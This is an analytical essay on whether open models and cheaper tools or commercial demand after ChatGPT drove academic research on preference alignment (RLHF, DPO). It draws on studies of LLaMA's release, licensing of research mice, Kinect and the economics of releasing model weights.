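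A better test would be to record which model each preference paper from 2023 trained and when the project began. Papers on GPT-J or GPT-2 could have been written without LLaMA, so a rise in those papers during the spring would point to ChatGPT as the cause, while a rise only in papers on LLaMA would point to the release of its weights. One statistical study has tried to measure how LLaMA's release affected research in general. Starting dates are harder to get, but code repositories and computing logs would often contain them, which would remove most of the guesswork about how long a paper takes.

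## Cheap tools before the surge and after its peak

Cheap tools were not enough to cause the surge in papers on preference alignment, because researchers also had them in two periods when such papers did not multiply. Before ChatGPT, academics could download large open models and fine-tune them with LoRA, but few of them worked on preferences. After 2024, DPO needed as little compute as before, but researchers turned to other methods.

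### What academics could use before ChatGPT

By the fall of 2022, most of the ingredients of a small RLHF project were free:

| Date | Release | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's RLHF code | A working example |
| About 2020 | TRL | PPO for small models, in the popular PyTorch software |
| June 2021 | GPT-J | An open model with 6 billion parameters |
| June 2021 | LoRA | Fine-tuning with much less memory |
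| February 2022 | GPT-NeoX-20B | An open model with 20 billion parameters |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's preference data | About 118,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected answer |
| May 2022 | Meta's OPT | Open models of many sizes |
| June 2022 | ILQL | An offline method |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | An open model with 176 billion parameters |
| October 2022 | RL4LMs | Software and tests for reinforcement learning on text |

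PPO with LoRA on GPT-J needed about 48 GB before activations, half the memory of four desktop RTX 3090s. GPT-NeoX-20B would have needed about 160 GB, which fits on four workstation GPUs. BLOOM was too large for most groups, since one frozen copy takes 352 GB. But from June 2021, memory alone did not prevent academics from trying RLHF on a 6-billion-parameter model.

### Two academic projects from 2022

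A Berkeley group invented implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) described in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. They wanted a method that could aim at any reward but was as simple as ordinary fine-tuning. ILQL trains a second network to estimate two quantities at each point in a text. Q is the reward to expect if the model writes a particular token next, and V is the reward to expect from the text so far. When the model writes, the software adjusts the probability of each token:

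new probability ∝ original probability · e^(β · (Q − V))

For example, suppose two tokens have original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and Q − V values of −0.1 and 0.2, and β is 4. Multiplying each probability by exp(β(Q − V)) gives 0.40 and 0.89, which become 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling so that they sum to 1. A year later, "Direct Preference Optimization" started from a similar formula that reweights whole answers instead of single tokens.

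In one test, the Berkeley group trained models on 4 million Reddit comments. An automatic filter gave each comment a reward of 0, −5 or −10, depending on how toxic it was. A model with ordinary fine-tuning averaged −3.51, one trained only on the non-toxic comments averaged −0.74, and one trained with ILQL averaged 0. Each model was a version of GPT-2 small, trained on one GPU for no more than 72 hours.

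Almost any university could have afforded this, but ILQL took about twice as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning and needed the extra network whenever the model generated text. The group trained on rewards such as filter scores and upvotes, not on pairs of answers, so the method was closely related to preference alignment but not the same.

In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues released the RL4LMs software, a benchmark of seven language tasks and a variant of PPO that ignores unlikely tokens during training. They worked at the Allen Institute, the University of Washington and the Fraunhofer research organization in Germany, among other places. Their models were small, with 117 million and 220 million parameters.

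Most of their rewards were automatic scores, but one experiment included all three steps of RLHF. The task was to write a sensible sentence containing a given set of concepts. Crowdworkers compared 417 pairs of sentences, and the researchers used their choices to train a reward model with 11 billion parameters. They then trained the small model to score well on it. Crowdworkers preferred its sentences to those of a model trained on a standard automatic score by 682 to 587, a win rate of only 54%. Still, the experiment shows that academics could do RLHF on a small scale before ChatGPT.

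### How much follow-up these projects drew

Few other academics followed. Nine days after ChatGPT's release, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published Hugging Face's guide *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which listed key works on RLHF for language models. The list has twelve entries, excluding Llama 2, which they must have added later. Eleven came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or Google, and the other was the RL4LMs paper. The list is selective, but it is consistent with the small literature that Kirk and colleagues found in February 2023.

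ILQL did attract one group outside universities. CarperAI, an open-source group with ties to the company Stability AI, had built it into trlX, an expanded version of TRL. According to the guide, trlX could already run PPO and ILQL on models with 33 billion parameters. The guide came out nine days after ChatGPT, and such software takes longer than that to write, so CarperAI was evidently working on open RLHF before ChatGPT appeared.

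### Were the models too weak?

Preference training worked on the open models of 2022, even though they were much worse than LLaMA. The best evidence comes from *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), which trained models from the open research group EleutherAI to summarize Reddit posts. At both 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, human judges preferred the PPO model's summaries to those of a supervised model of the same size more than 70% of the time.

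But a model that beats a weak one can still be a poor chatbot, as Dolly was, which Databricks also built on an EleutherAI model. Weak models may explain why nobody had a convincing open assistant in 2022, but researchers can study a training method without a convincing assistant. Academics were also using far smaller models than were available. When the RL4LMs paper appeared, GPT-J had been out for 16 months and was about 50 times the size of the paper's smaller model.

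### Was reinforcement learning too hard to run?

According to Hugging Face's guide, people had long thought it impossible to train a language model with reinforcement learning. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that training often diverged unless they turned off dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They wrote in October 2022 that researchers had reached "relatively little consensus" on whether reinforcement learning was worth the trouble compared with collecting more examples.

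Havrilla and colleagues blamed a lack of open software and datasets for limiting academic work on RLHF. They called reinforcement learning "notoriously brittle" and reported that generating new answers could take up to ten times as long as the training step that used them. Several of their remedies, including LoRA, together cut the memory overhead for GPT-J by up to 75%.

However, academics did not have to use PPO. ILQL did not require the model to generate new answers during training. With good preference data, academics in 2021 could also have carried out the simple recipe that RAFT introduced in April 2023.

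Havrilla and colleagues' timings show how cheap preference training could be with the tools of 2022. They trained GPT-NeoX-20B with ILQL on Anthropic's dialogues until its reward stopped improving:

| Method | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | 32 | 156 | 83 | −1.88 |
| ILQL with LoRA | 16 | 28 | 7.5 | −1.89 |

The model, the data, LoRA and ILQL were all public by June 2022, but most academics lacked software that combined them at this scale until trlX became available toward the end of the year. The complete set of tools was therefore available for at most a few months before ChatGPT. DPO took about five months to catch on after its publication, so the lack of a surge in those few months is weak evidence that a complete set of cheap tools could not have started one. The longer period without a surge after June 2021 does show that open weights and LoRA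 were not enough by themselves.

### Had nobody shown that preference training paid?

OpenAI had shown with InstructGPT in March 2022 that preference alignment could work, but it kept the data private. Seven months later, Ramamurthy and colleagues noted that they could not compare their results with InstructGPT's. They were still asking in their abstract whether reinforcement learning was practical for language research, and their answer was mostly yes. In a test on film reviews, a learned reward gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on five times as much data.

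The doubt they described was scientific, about whether this method beat simpler methods. ChatGPT largely settled that question in public, but it also revealed a market. The low academic activity in 2022 therefore suggests that academics lacked a convincing demonstration, but not that they were waiting for companies to pay for the skill.

Difficulty and doubt probably discouraged researchers together, because people will put up with a difficult method if they believe it works. Many groups were trying to reproduce RLHF by May 2023, although PPO was still unstable and DPO had only just appeared. Better software and LLaMA had made the work somewhat easier, but PPO's basic problems were the same as in 2022. Researchers' greater willingness to face those problems is the best sign that ChatGPT had an effect separate from that of easier tools.

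### How attention moved after 2024

The best figures for the later period come from *Paper Espresso*, which four researchers in Singapore published in April 2026. It covers 13,388 papers, the 2% to 3% of arXiv that Hugging Face users picked out over 35 months, and a Google Gemini model wrote their topic labels and keywords. Researchers at both companies and universities wrote these papers, and the published shares do not separate the two groups.

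Among reinforcement learning papers, RLHF's share fell sharply from about 25% in mid-2024, while GRPO's reached about 65% by early 2025. The same shift occurred among papers on large language models in general, where both RLHF and DPO declined.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. In most of this work, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a number with the correct solution. This is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. GRPO credits each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. The average replaces PPO's critic, and the program replaces the reward model.

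GRPO needs about as much memory as DPO, since both keep only the model in training and a frozen reference copy, but GRPO has to generate new answers throughout training. Researchers moved from DPO to GRPO even though it takes more computing time, the opposite of what one would expect if computing needs had determined their choice.

### Why a falling share may not be a falling count

A topic's share of papers can fall while its number of papers rises. If a field grows from 100 papers a month to 300, and the share on RLHF falls from 25% to 10%, the number of RLHF papers rises from 25 to 30. This matters for the *Paper Espresso* collection, where reinforcement learning grew quickly in 2025 and the whole collection grew from 259 papers in May 2023 to 923 in October 2025. Research as a whole also expanded. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 14,399 accepted papers at their five conferences in 2024 and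 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with the same number of papers in both years would have lost more than a quarter of its share.

The monthly shares are also based on few papers. The collection has 1,268 papers on reinforcement learning, an average of 36 a month, so a quarter of an average month's papers is nine. The monthly count was probably lower in mid-2024, before the topic took off. One paper can have both keywords, and some authors may have dropped the term RLHF while still training on preferences.

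Rapid decline is also normal in this collection. The median topic took eight months to reach its peak share and one month to lose half of it. Part of that drop is probably noise, since the highest month in a small sample tends to be high partly by chance. Instruction tuning, however, took seven months to lose half its peak share. Readers' votes measure excitement better than they measure steady work, so a drop in excitement would not by itself show that academics had stopped publishing on preferences.

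### The supply side's reply

Many people date the change from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Supporters of the supply account can point out that R1 came with open weights and a detailed description of its training. Cheap reproductions followed within days. Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley released TinyZero, which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve an arithmetic puzzle for less than $30. A program can check solutions to such puzzles for free, whereas preference data requires people or a strong model to judge the answers. On this view, academics moved because a new topic had become cheap to study, just as preference alignment had in 2023.

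GRPO was not new when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek had published the method eleven months earlier, and the Allen Institute had coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in November 2024. As with LoRA and GPT-J, a usable tool was public for some time, but most researchers took it up only after a famous success. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but kept its weights private. Monthly counts of academic papers on verifiable rewards between o1 and R1 would help show whether researchers responded to the product or waited for the open model.

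Supporters of the supply account can also argue that preference alignment had run out of easy problems. If the algorithm matters as little as Lambert thinks, another variant of DPO was unlikely to reveal much by the end of 2024. RLHF's share also peaked about half a year before R1, which fits a topic already losing its appeal. A method can still be useful after it is exhausted as a research topic, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from late 2025, used versions of DPO.

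Fashion is another possible explanation. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation with Lambert, Timbers, who was about to leave the Allen Institute, said that DPO began to disappear from the leading companies' methods with R1. He thought some of these changes had more to do with "what's in fashion" than with careful experiments. Lambert remembers DPO being as exciting to work on in 2024 as reinforcement learning was in 2025 and tool use in 2026. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) likewise describes a field that moved through "successive centers of gravity", beginning with PPO and then methods like DPO. The TRL library supported both, so having a tool available did not keep researchers on one topic.

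The change also fits the demand account poorly, because companies still valued preference data. Timbers said that most of them had dropped DPO but still used preferences in the reinforcement learning stage, and that Nvidia had reported large gains from ordinary RLHF in one of its 2026 models. If academics had followed what companies paid for, they would have had good reason to keep studying preferences alongside verifiable rewards. The fall in share suggests that many preferred the newer topic, but only a count of academic papers could show how many gave up the old one.

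## Natural experiments in opening a research tool

The dates of papers cannot show whether academics would have taken up preference alignment without open models. For questions like this, economists look for a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. If a research tool suddenly becomes cheap for some scientists but not others, the later difference between the groups is an estimate of the tool's effect.

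*Position* (2025), which argues for a rule requiring AI companies to release small open models, calls the response to LLaMA a natural experiment. It counts about 15,800 citations of the original LLaMA paper and more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used models derived from LLaMA. Many people clearly used LLaMA, but the paper has no comparison group, so the counts cannot show what those people would have done without it.

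### LLaMA and coding activity

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) uses other programmers as a comparison group for language model researchers. It counts the weekly contributions of about 6,400 researchers and about 4,800 other programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, over 21 weeks around LLaMA's release.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the researchers made 10 contributions a week before the release and 18 afterwards, while the other programmers went from 10 to 12. The researchers' contributions rose by 8, but the other group's rose by 2, which suggests that some of the researchers' increase would have happened anyway. The estimated effect is 6 contributions a week, or 60% of the original 10. The method assumes that without LLaMA the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

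Habibi estimated that the release raised researchers' activity by 40% to 140%, depending on the statistical method and the number of weeks in the comparison. The estimates for academics and for people in industry also depend on the period:

| Period | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Longer period | 135% to 145% | 89% to 113% |
| Short window that excludes GPT-4 | 31% to 59% | 40% to 75% |

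The figures for the longer period fit the supply account, because academics had fewer alternatives to LLaMA than company researchers did. But OpenAI released GPT-4 only 18 days after LLaMA, so those figures also include its effects. Habibi used the short window to exclude them. The estimates there were smaller, as expected, since activity built up gradually after the release, but industry rather than academia was slightly ahead. The claim that LLaMA helped academics more therefore depends on data from the weeks when GPT-4 was also available.

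Even the short window does not isolate the effect of LLaMA's release, because OpenAI opened its cheap ChatGPT API within days, and language model researchers had more use for the API than most other programmers did.

The weeks before LLaMA's release cause a more serious problem. The researchers' activity was already rising then, so some of the later increase may be the same trend continuing. All of those weeks also came after ChatGPT's release, so Habibi's comparison can't separate a delayed reaction to ChatGPT from an effect of LLaMA.

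Activity also dipped in the week of the release, perhaps because people were trying out the new model. Habibi left that week out of the main estimates. This makes little difference to an average over a couple of months, but it could matter over two or three weeks.

Habibi acknowledges these problems, writing that the data and method "prevent strong causal claims". Habibi aimed to show that opening a model can stimulate research, and used GitHub contributions as a rough measure of research activity. But someone can contribute far more code without writing another paper, and the study covers all kinds of language model research. Its estimates are reasonable evidence that LLaMA made researchers more active, but they cannot show how many turned to preference alignment.

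### Engineered mice

The best-known study of this kind has a much better comparison group. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice for medical research, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its license required scientists to report their progress every year, restricted informal sharing of mice and entitled DuPont to revenue from any resulting commercial product. Making a new mouse from scratch took at least 18 months. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to let academics use both kinds of mouse under a simple free license.

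A third kind, knock-out mice, had always been openly available because the University of Utah never enforced its patent. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these and naturally occurring mutants as the comparison group. The study covered 2,171 mice, 130 of them affected by the agreements. Each mouse had its own founding article, which later users of the mouse normally cited. The economists tracked citations to these articles through 2006, allowing two years after each agreement for new papers to appear.

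The 2009 draft of the study reports these changes, relative to the comparison group:

| Citations of the affected mice | Change |
|---|---|
| All citations per year | +30% |
| In the first three years after the two-year delay | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13%, not statistically significant |
| New keywords in the citing papers | +26% |
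| Keywords already linked to the mouse | No significant change |

Most of the increase came from newcomers, who took the research in new directions. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) includes a graph of this pattern. New keywords normally become rarer as an article ages, because later papers cover the same ground. After 1999, they kept getting rarer for knock-out mice but became more common again for Cre-lox and Onco mice. In the published version, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) also found that cheaper access did not reduce the creation of new mice, a possible concern if inventors could no longer charge for them.

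Scientists had found Cre-lox mice hard to get at all. After the Cre-lox agreement, citations of the mice in basic research journals rose by 120%, with no change in applied journals. Onco mice had been available from a nonprofit laboratory, but anyone who used them without a license risked a lawsuit, particularly in applied work. After the Onco agreement, citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic journals. LLaMA resembles the Cre-lox case for universities, since they had no comparable model before it. Llama 2 was closer to the Onco case, because its license removed a legal obstacle to commercial use.

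The study is convincing mainly because demand was probably the same for both groups. Murray and colleagues found no evidence that interest in Cre-lox or Onco mice was growing faster than interest in knock-out mice, and citation trends did not differ significantly before the agreements. But their year-by-year estimates were imprecise because the affected group was small. Habibi had no comparison group equivalent to the knock-out mice. A closer comparison group would be language researchers whose work did not need model weights, such as those who studied models by prompting them, because ChatGPT affected them too.

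The mouse study is strong evidence that cheap access can bring many new academics into a field, as the supply account requires. But it also weakens that account, because the newcomers spread across many subjects, as the users of open weights did in the CSET sample, rather than concentrating in one. The study had no equivalent of DPO, which has only one use.

### A game controller and satellite pictures

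Microsoft released Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console, on 4 November 2010. It cost $150, while the 3D cameras researchers had been using cost $10,000 to $20,000. A maker of electronics kits offered a $2,000 prize for software that would connect Kinect to other devices, and a Spanish student won it within a week. Microsoft at first threatened to involve the police but later welcomed the experiments.

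Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied publications in computer science and electrical engineering from 2007 to 2014. They matched motion-sensing researchers with others who had similar publication rates, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics. After Kinect's release, the motion-sensing researchers published more and moved further from their earlier subjects. The effects were largest among those new to motion sensing. One of them, who had studied sound waves, began using sound and video together to detect seizures in infants.

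This result has a weakness that the mouse study avoids. Furman and Teodoridis defined newcomers as people who started publishing on motion sensing after Kinect appeared. These people had by definition changed direction, so it is not surprising that their work became more varied. The study is better evidence of what researchers did with Kinect than of how many it attracted. Publicity around Kinect may also have drawn some of the newcomers, since Microsoft sold more than 8 million units in two months.

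The comparison with DPO is still useful because Kinect made motion-sensing research easier as well as cheaper. Researchers had previously written their own software to work out depth and movement from images, and Kinect did much of this for them. Furman and Teodoridis think this mattered more than the price, although they accept that the price may have tempted outsiders to experiment. In an earlier paper on Kinect, *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, Teodoridis found that the drop in cost reduced teams' need for motion-sensing specialists and made it easier for specialists from other fields to take part. DPO similarly let language researchers train on preferences without knowing much about reinforcement learning.

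Another case is Landsat, NASA's long-running program of satellite photographs of the Earth. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* used about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors and found that the quantity and quality of research both rose substantially when the images became cheaper and easier to share.

### How far money moves research

All of these studies examine what happens when a tool becomes cheaper. Supporting the demand account requires evidence that researchers move to topics where there is more money, and economists have studied that with natural experiments too.

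The effect of market size on innovation is hard to measure because a good invention also creates its own market. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using population changes in the United States, which drug companies did not cause. As the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank relative to the market for drugs that middle-aged people take. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs. Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015), using newer data and a different method, estimated an increase of only about 0.23% in new drugs. It is fairly well established that larger markets lead to more new drugs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

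These results are better evidence for Schmookler's theory than his own correlations were, but like those correlations, they fit a company's interest in preference alignment much better than a professor's.

Kyle Myers studied academics directly in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020). NIH usually lets scientists propose their own projects, but it sometimes invites applications on a particular subject. Myers measured how close these subjects were to scientists' earlier work and how much money was on offer, then estimated how much it took to get scientists to apply on less familiar subjects. Myers found that scientists did respond to money, but even a slight change of direction took a substantial amount.

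Taken alone, this is a problem for the demand account, because most academics received no money from companies for working on preferences. But changing topics in 2023 was probably much easier for a language researcher than for a biologist. A biologist may have to give up animals, equipment and years of skill with them, while a language researcher could often keep the same computers and most of the same software. ChatGPT had also made some existing topics look pointless, so researchers had less to lose by leaving them. Doctoral students who had not yet chosen a subject had almost nothing to lose, and a well-paid job in industry may be a stronger incentive than a grant.

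Easier tools also make it easier to switch topics, so they should make researchers more responsive to money. A student who needs a year to learn PPO may not do it for a modest improvement in job prospects, but one who can get DPO running in a week might. It would then be a mistake to add up separate effects of demand and supply, because the same commercial interest would attract more people once the tools were easier to use.

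### Image generators as a comparison

Image generators offer a comparison within AI because their weights were openly available before ChatGPT. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from text, on 22 August 2022. If open weights were enough to lead academics to work on preference alignment, papers on training image generators with human judgements should have appeared soon after.

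In November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros at Berkeley published *InstructPix2Pix*, for which they trained Stable Diffusion to edit pictures according to written instructions. Academics could evidently do a substantial training project with the model's open weights in under three months.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, which Kimin Lee and colleagues at Google and Berkeley posted on 23 February 2023, was one of the earliest papers on training an image generator with human judgements. It appeared six months after Stable Diffusion, twelve weeks after ChatGPT and one day before LLaMA. People marked whether each picture matched its description. The researchers trained a reward model on these marks, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with more weight on the pictures that the reward model scored highly. This was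 close to preference alignment but not quite the same, because people judged pictures one at a time rather than comparing them.

Three groups soon collected large sets of human choices between pictures and used them to train reward models. A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong published *Human Preference Score* in March, a Tsinghua-led group published *ImageReward* in April, and researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stability AI published *Pick-a-Pic* in May.

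These dates count against the strongest version of the supply account, since open weights were available for six months before the papers began to appear. They do not fit commercial demand especially well either, because Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 already had paying customers in 2022, so companies had reason to want better pictures before ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed the reputation of training on human judgements, and researchers in image generation then tried it on a model they already had. Publicity and the spread of a successful idea explain the timing better than either open weights or a new market.

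The evidence is weaker than the dates suggest. The Berkeley group trained its editing model on examples that other models had generated, while the later groups had to gather judgements from people, which takes time. Lee's group may also have started before ChatGPT's release. All of these projects needed open weights or large collections of pictures that people had made with open models, so the supply of open models still determined who could do the work.

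DPO was slow to spread to image generators too. Bram Wallace and colleagues at Salesforce and Stanford adapted it to Stable Diffusion in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, posted in November 2023. By then, Stable Diffusion's weights had been public for 15 months, *Pick-a-Pic* and DPO for about six months, and Zephyr for less than a month.

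## Whether companies also created the supply

In the studies of mice, game controllers and satellite pictures, a tool became cheap for reasons that had little to do with the scientists who later took it up. Microsoft, for example, designed Kinect for video games. Economists could therefore treat the tool as a cause separate from scientists' demand. Open language models are a harder case because Meta may have released LLaMA in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. If so, commercial demand produced part of the supply.

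### Where the tools came from

The six main tools for academic preference research all relied on companies to some degree. Companies made three of them, and university groups led work on the other three.

| Tool | Released | Main makers | What it owed to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | June 2021 | Microsoft | Everything |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Meta | Everything |
| QLoRA | May 2023 | University of Washington | LLaMA, its main test model |
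| DPO | May 2023 | Stanford | Preference data and a judge for its tests |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | Mistral | Everything |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | Tsinghua University | GPT-4's judgements |

Microsoft researchers published LoRA 17 months before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. It may have been a response to an older commercial interest. Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, as Quanta Magazine notes, and the LoRA team tested the method on GPT-3.

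Mistral, by contrast, very likely owed its early funding to ChatGPT. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in spring 2023 and raised more than €100 million within weeks, before they had a product. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) lists Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies that released open models after Meta, and cites evidence that open models and their makers have multiplied faster than closed ones since 2023.

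University researchers invented DPO, and their acknowledgements mention no company. Rafailov and colleagues thanked Stanford's education and AI institutes for a seed grant, a Stanford center for some of the computing, and the US Office of Naval Research. But they used preference data from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they relied on GPT-4 for most of the judging, which spared them most of the cost of human evaluation. To justify using GPT-4, they compared its choices between summaries with those of human volunteers. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with a person 67% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 65% of the time.

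Academics already depended on companies in this way before ChatGPT and LLaMA appeared. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) examined about 1.2 million papers from 2012 to 2021 and found that academics wrote a smaller share of papers without company co-authors in subjects whose abstracts mentioned computing power more. Such mentions are only a rough guide to how much computing power the research used. The paper also describes academics turning to cheaper research and to open models that companies had trained.

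### Preference data from GPT-4

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shows most directly how a commercial product became an academic tool. It used 63,967 instructions from six public datasets, about 20,000 of them from ShareGPT's collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For each instruction, four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, wrote answers. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard as well as Alpaca, Vicuna and other open models.

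GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers to an instruction together, which made the scores more consistent, and gave a reason for each score. This produced more than a million scores. Four answers can form up to six pairs, and the dataset has 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's human data on helpfulness.

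GPT-4's judgements were a fair substitute for human ones. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model only on these judgements and tested it on four sets of human choices. It picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% to 60.1% for three earlier open reward models on the same sets. Adding human data to its training raised its score to 71.0%.

The researchers, some of whom worked for Tencent and other companies, wrote that they had built the dataset because learning from feedback was "widely adopted by leading corporations" but "scarcely used in open-source models", mainly for lack of data. Their explanation combines both accounts, since companies had shown that the technique was worth having, but open groups could not use it until somebody provided cheap data. OpenAI helped to provide that data only by selling access to GPT-4.

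### Why a company gives a model away

Training a model costs millions of dollars, so it is puzzling that companies give some of them away. Habibi, whose study of LLaMA and coding activity appeared in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, also built an economic model of the decision. A company owns a language model and uses it in its own products, which earn more as the model gets better. Each year it can keep the model closed and sell access to outsiders, or open it permanently. If it opens the model, outsiders who adapt it to their own uses also improve it:

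quality next year if open = q + ψK + φL

quality next year if closed = q + ψK

q is the model's present quality, K is the computing power the company uses to adapt it, L is the computing power outsiders use, and ψ and φ measure how effectively that computing power improves quality. Habibi sets both ψ and φ to 0.5 as a starting point. If the company uses 10 units and outsiders would use 30, an open model improves by 20 points and a closed one by 5. The company must then weigh the value of the 15 extra points against the sales it would lose by opening the model.

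Invented figures for three companies show how the answer depends on how many products could use the model:

| Company | Points outsiders add | Value of a point to its products | Gain from opening | Sales given up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with few products | 15 | $0.2 million | $3 million | $20 million | Keep closed |
| Large company with many products | 12 | $2 million | $24 million | $16 million | Open |
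| Company that owns almost every product | 1 | $4 million | $4 million | $5 million | Keep closed |

Companies with a middling share of the possible uses have the most to gain from opening their models. A start-up has little use for a better model except to sell it, and a company that owns almost all of the uses has few outsiders left to help it. Even the largest companies have a modest share. Of the technical categories that Habibi counted in patent applications on generating text, Meta's applications covered 11%, Microsoft's 12%, Google's 13% and IBM's 25%.

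Whether a company releases its model openly also depends on its lead over the best free model. If the lead is small, few outsiders will pay for access, so the company loses little by releasing the model. Above a certain lead, it gains more by selling access. A company slightly ahead therefore benefits if outsiders are good at improving open models, while one far ahead benefits if they are bad at it and might even lobby for restrictions.

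Habibi checked part of this against 86 models that had scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge:

- For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it.
- For-profit developers other than the largest were about 18 points less likely to open a model than universities and other nonprofit developers.
- Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit companies.

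By this estimate, the three giants were about as willing to open a model as nonprofits were. But the margin of error on the 21-point figure runs from about 3 to 39 points, and the figure covers only three companies, which behaved differently. Google kept its best models closed and opened smaller ones, while Meta opened its best. These correlations fit the theory but don't show that companies reason this way.

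The theory does not settle whether ChatGPT encouraged companies to open their models. A bigger chatbot market makes a better model worth more to the company's own products, which favors opening, but it also raises the price of access, which favors staying closed. Habibi's model has only one company that sells access, and Habibi leaves competition between developers to later research, so the model does not cover Meta's position in early 2023, when a rival's closed product was getting most of the attention.

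### What Meta said

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gave open science as the reason for the release. Meta wanted to help researchers who lacked large computers, and argued that testing new ideas on small models takes far less computing power. It also cited a commercial advantage, saying such models are easier to adapt to "specific potential product use cases". The same day, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was trying to create buzz for its own technology in a field where Google and Microsoft had been getting the attention.

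Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke more openly about business later that year. In remarks that Habibi quotes, he said he wanted to build generative AI into "every single one of our products" and did not expect LLaMA to earn much soon. This is close to what the theory would predict for a company with many products and no chatbot to sell.

Meta was already giving models to researchers before ChatGPT, having released OPT in May 2022. LLaMA was trained between December 2022 and February 2023, according to its documentation, and a project of that size was probably planned before ChatGPT's release. Meta would therefore probably have built LLaMA anyway, although ChatGPT may have affected how quickly and with how much publicity Meta released it. Llama 2, with its commercial license, looks more like a response to the market.

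Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026) suggests that companies open models for long-term reasons. They studied models on Hugging Face, assuming that developers first choose how open to make a model and others then decide which model to build on. They estimated that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half its immediate cost. In their account, the rest of the benefit comes later, when the company learns from what outsiders have built and its next model attracts more users.

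The method partly determines the result. Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, so any cost that immediate benefits do not cover must count as long-term value. A company that opened a model to spite a rival, or because its researchers insisted, would therefore appear to be investing in the future. Jamison and Yu also call their estimates preliminary. They review another possible motive from a 2025 paper by Leisten, who argued that a free model can pay for itself by increasing demand for related services such as hosting.

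If companies gain from outsiders improving their models, academic papers are part of that gain. Meta, which used DPO to train Llama 3, could benefit from a better version of DPO without hiring the people who developed it. Companies could then get useful research from academics without paying them, as long as they made the research possible.

### What researchers gave as their reasons

Rafailov and colleagues said they developed DPO because RLHF is difficult, and described reinforcement learning on large language models as a "major practical challenge". As background, they call the conversational and coding abilities of models trained with RLHF impressive, but they do not mention how much money those models might make. They concluded that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to training models on human preferences.

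This is good evidence that the inventors thought of their work as a technical problem. It is weaker evidence about why they chose that problem, since academic papers rarely discuss career plans or what was in the news. One piece of evidence against ChatGPT's influence is that the inventors took the exact solution to the RLHF problem from earlier research, and describe it as "straightforward to show". People could have combined it with the Bradley-Terry formula years before.

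Interviews give better evidence of why people changed topic. Many researchers told Quanta Magazine that they had lost their old subject. Iz Beltagy said that many of the problems researchers worked on disappeared "in a day". The linguist R. Thomas McCoy said it was normal for a rival to overtake one project, but that ChatGPT had done this to "entire types of research". Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, said older students "really had to pivot hard", and Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, remembered students forming support groups.

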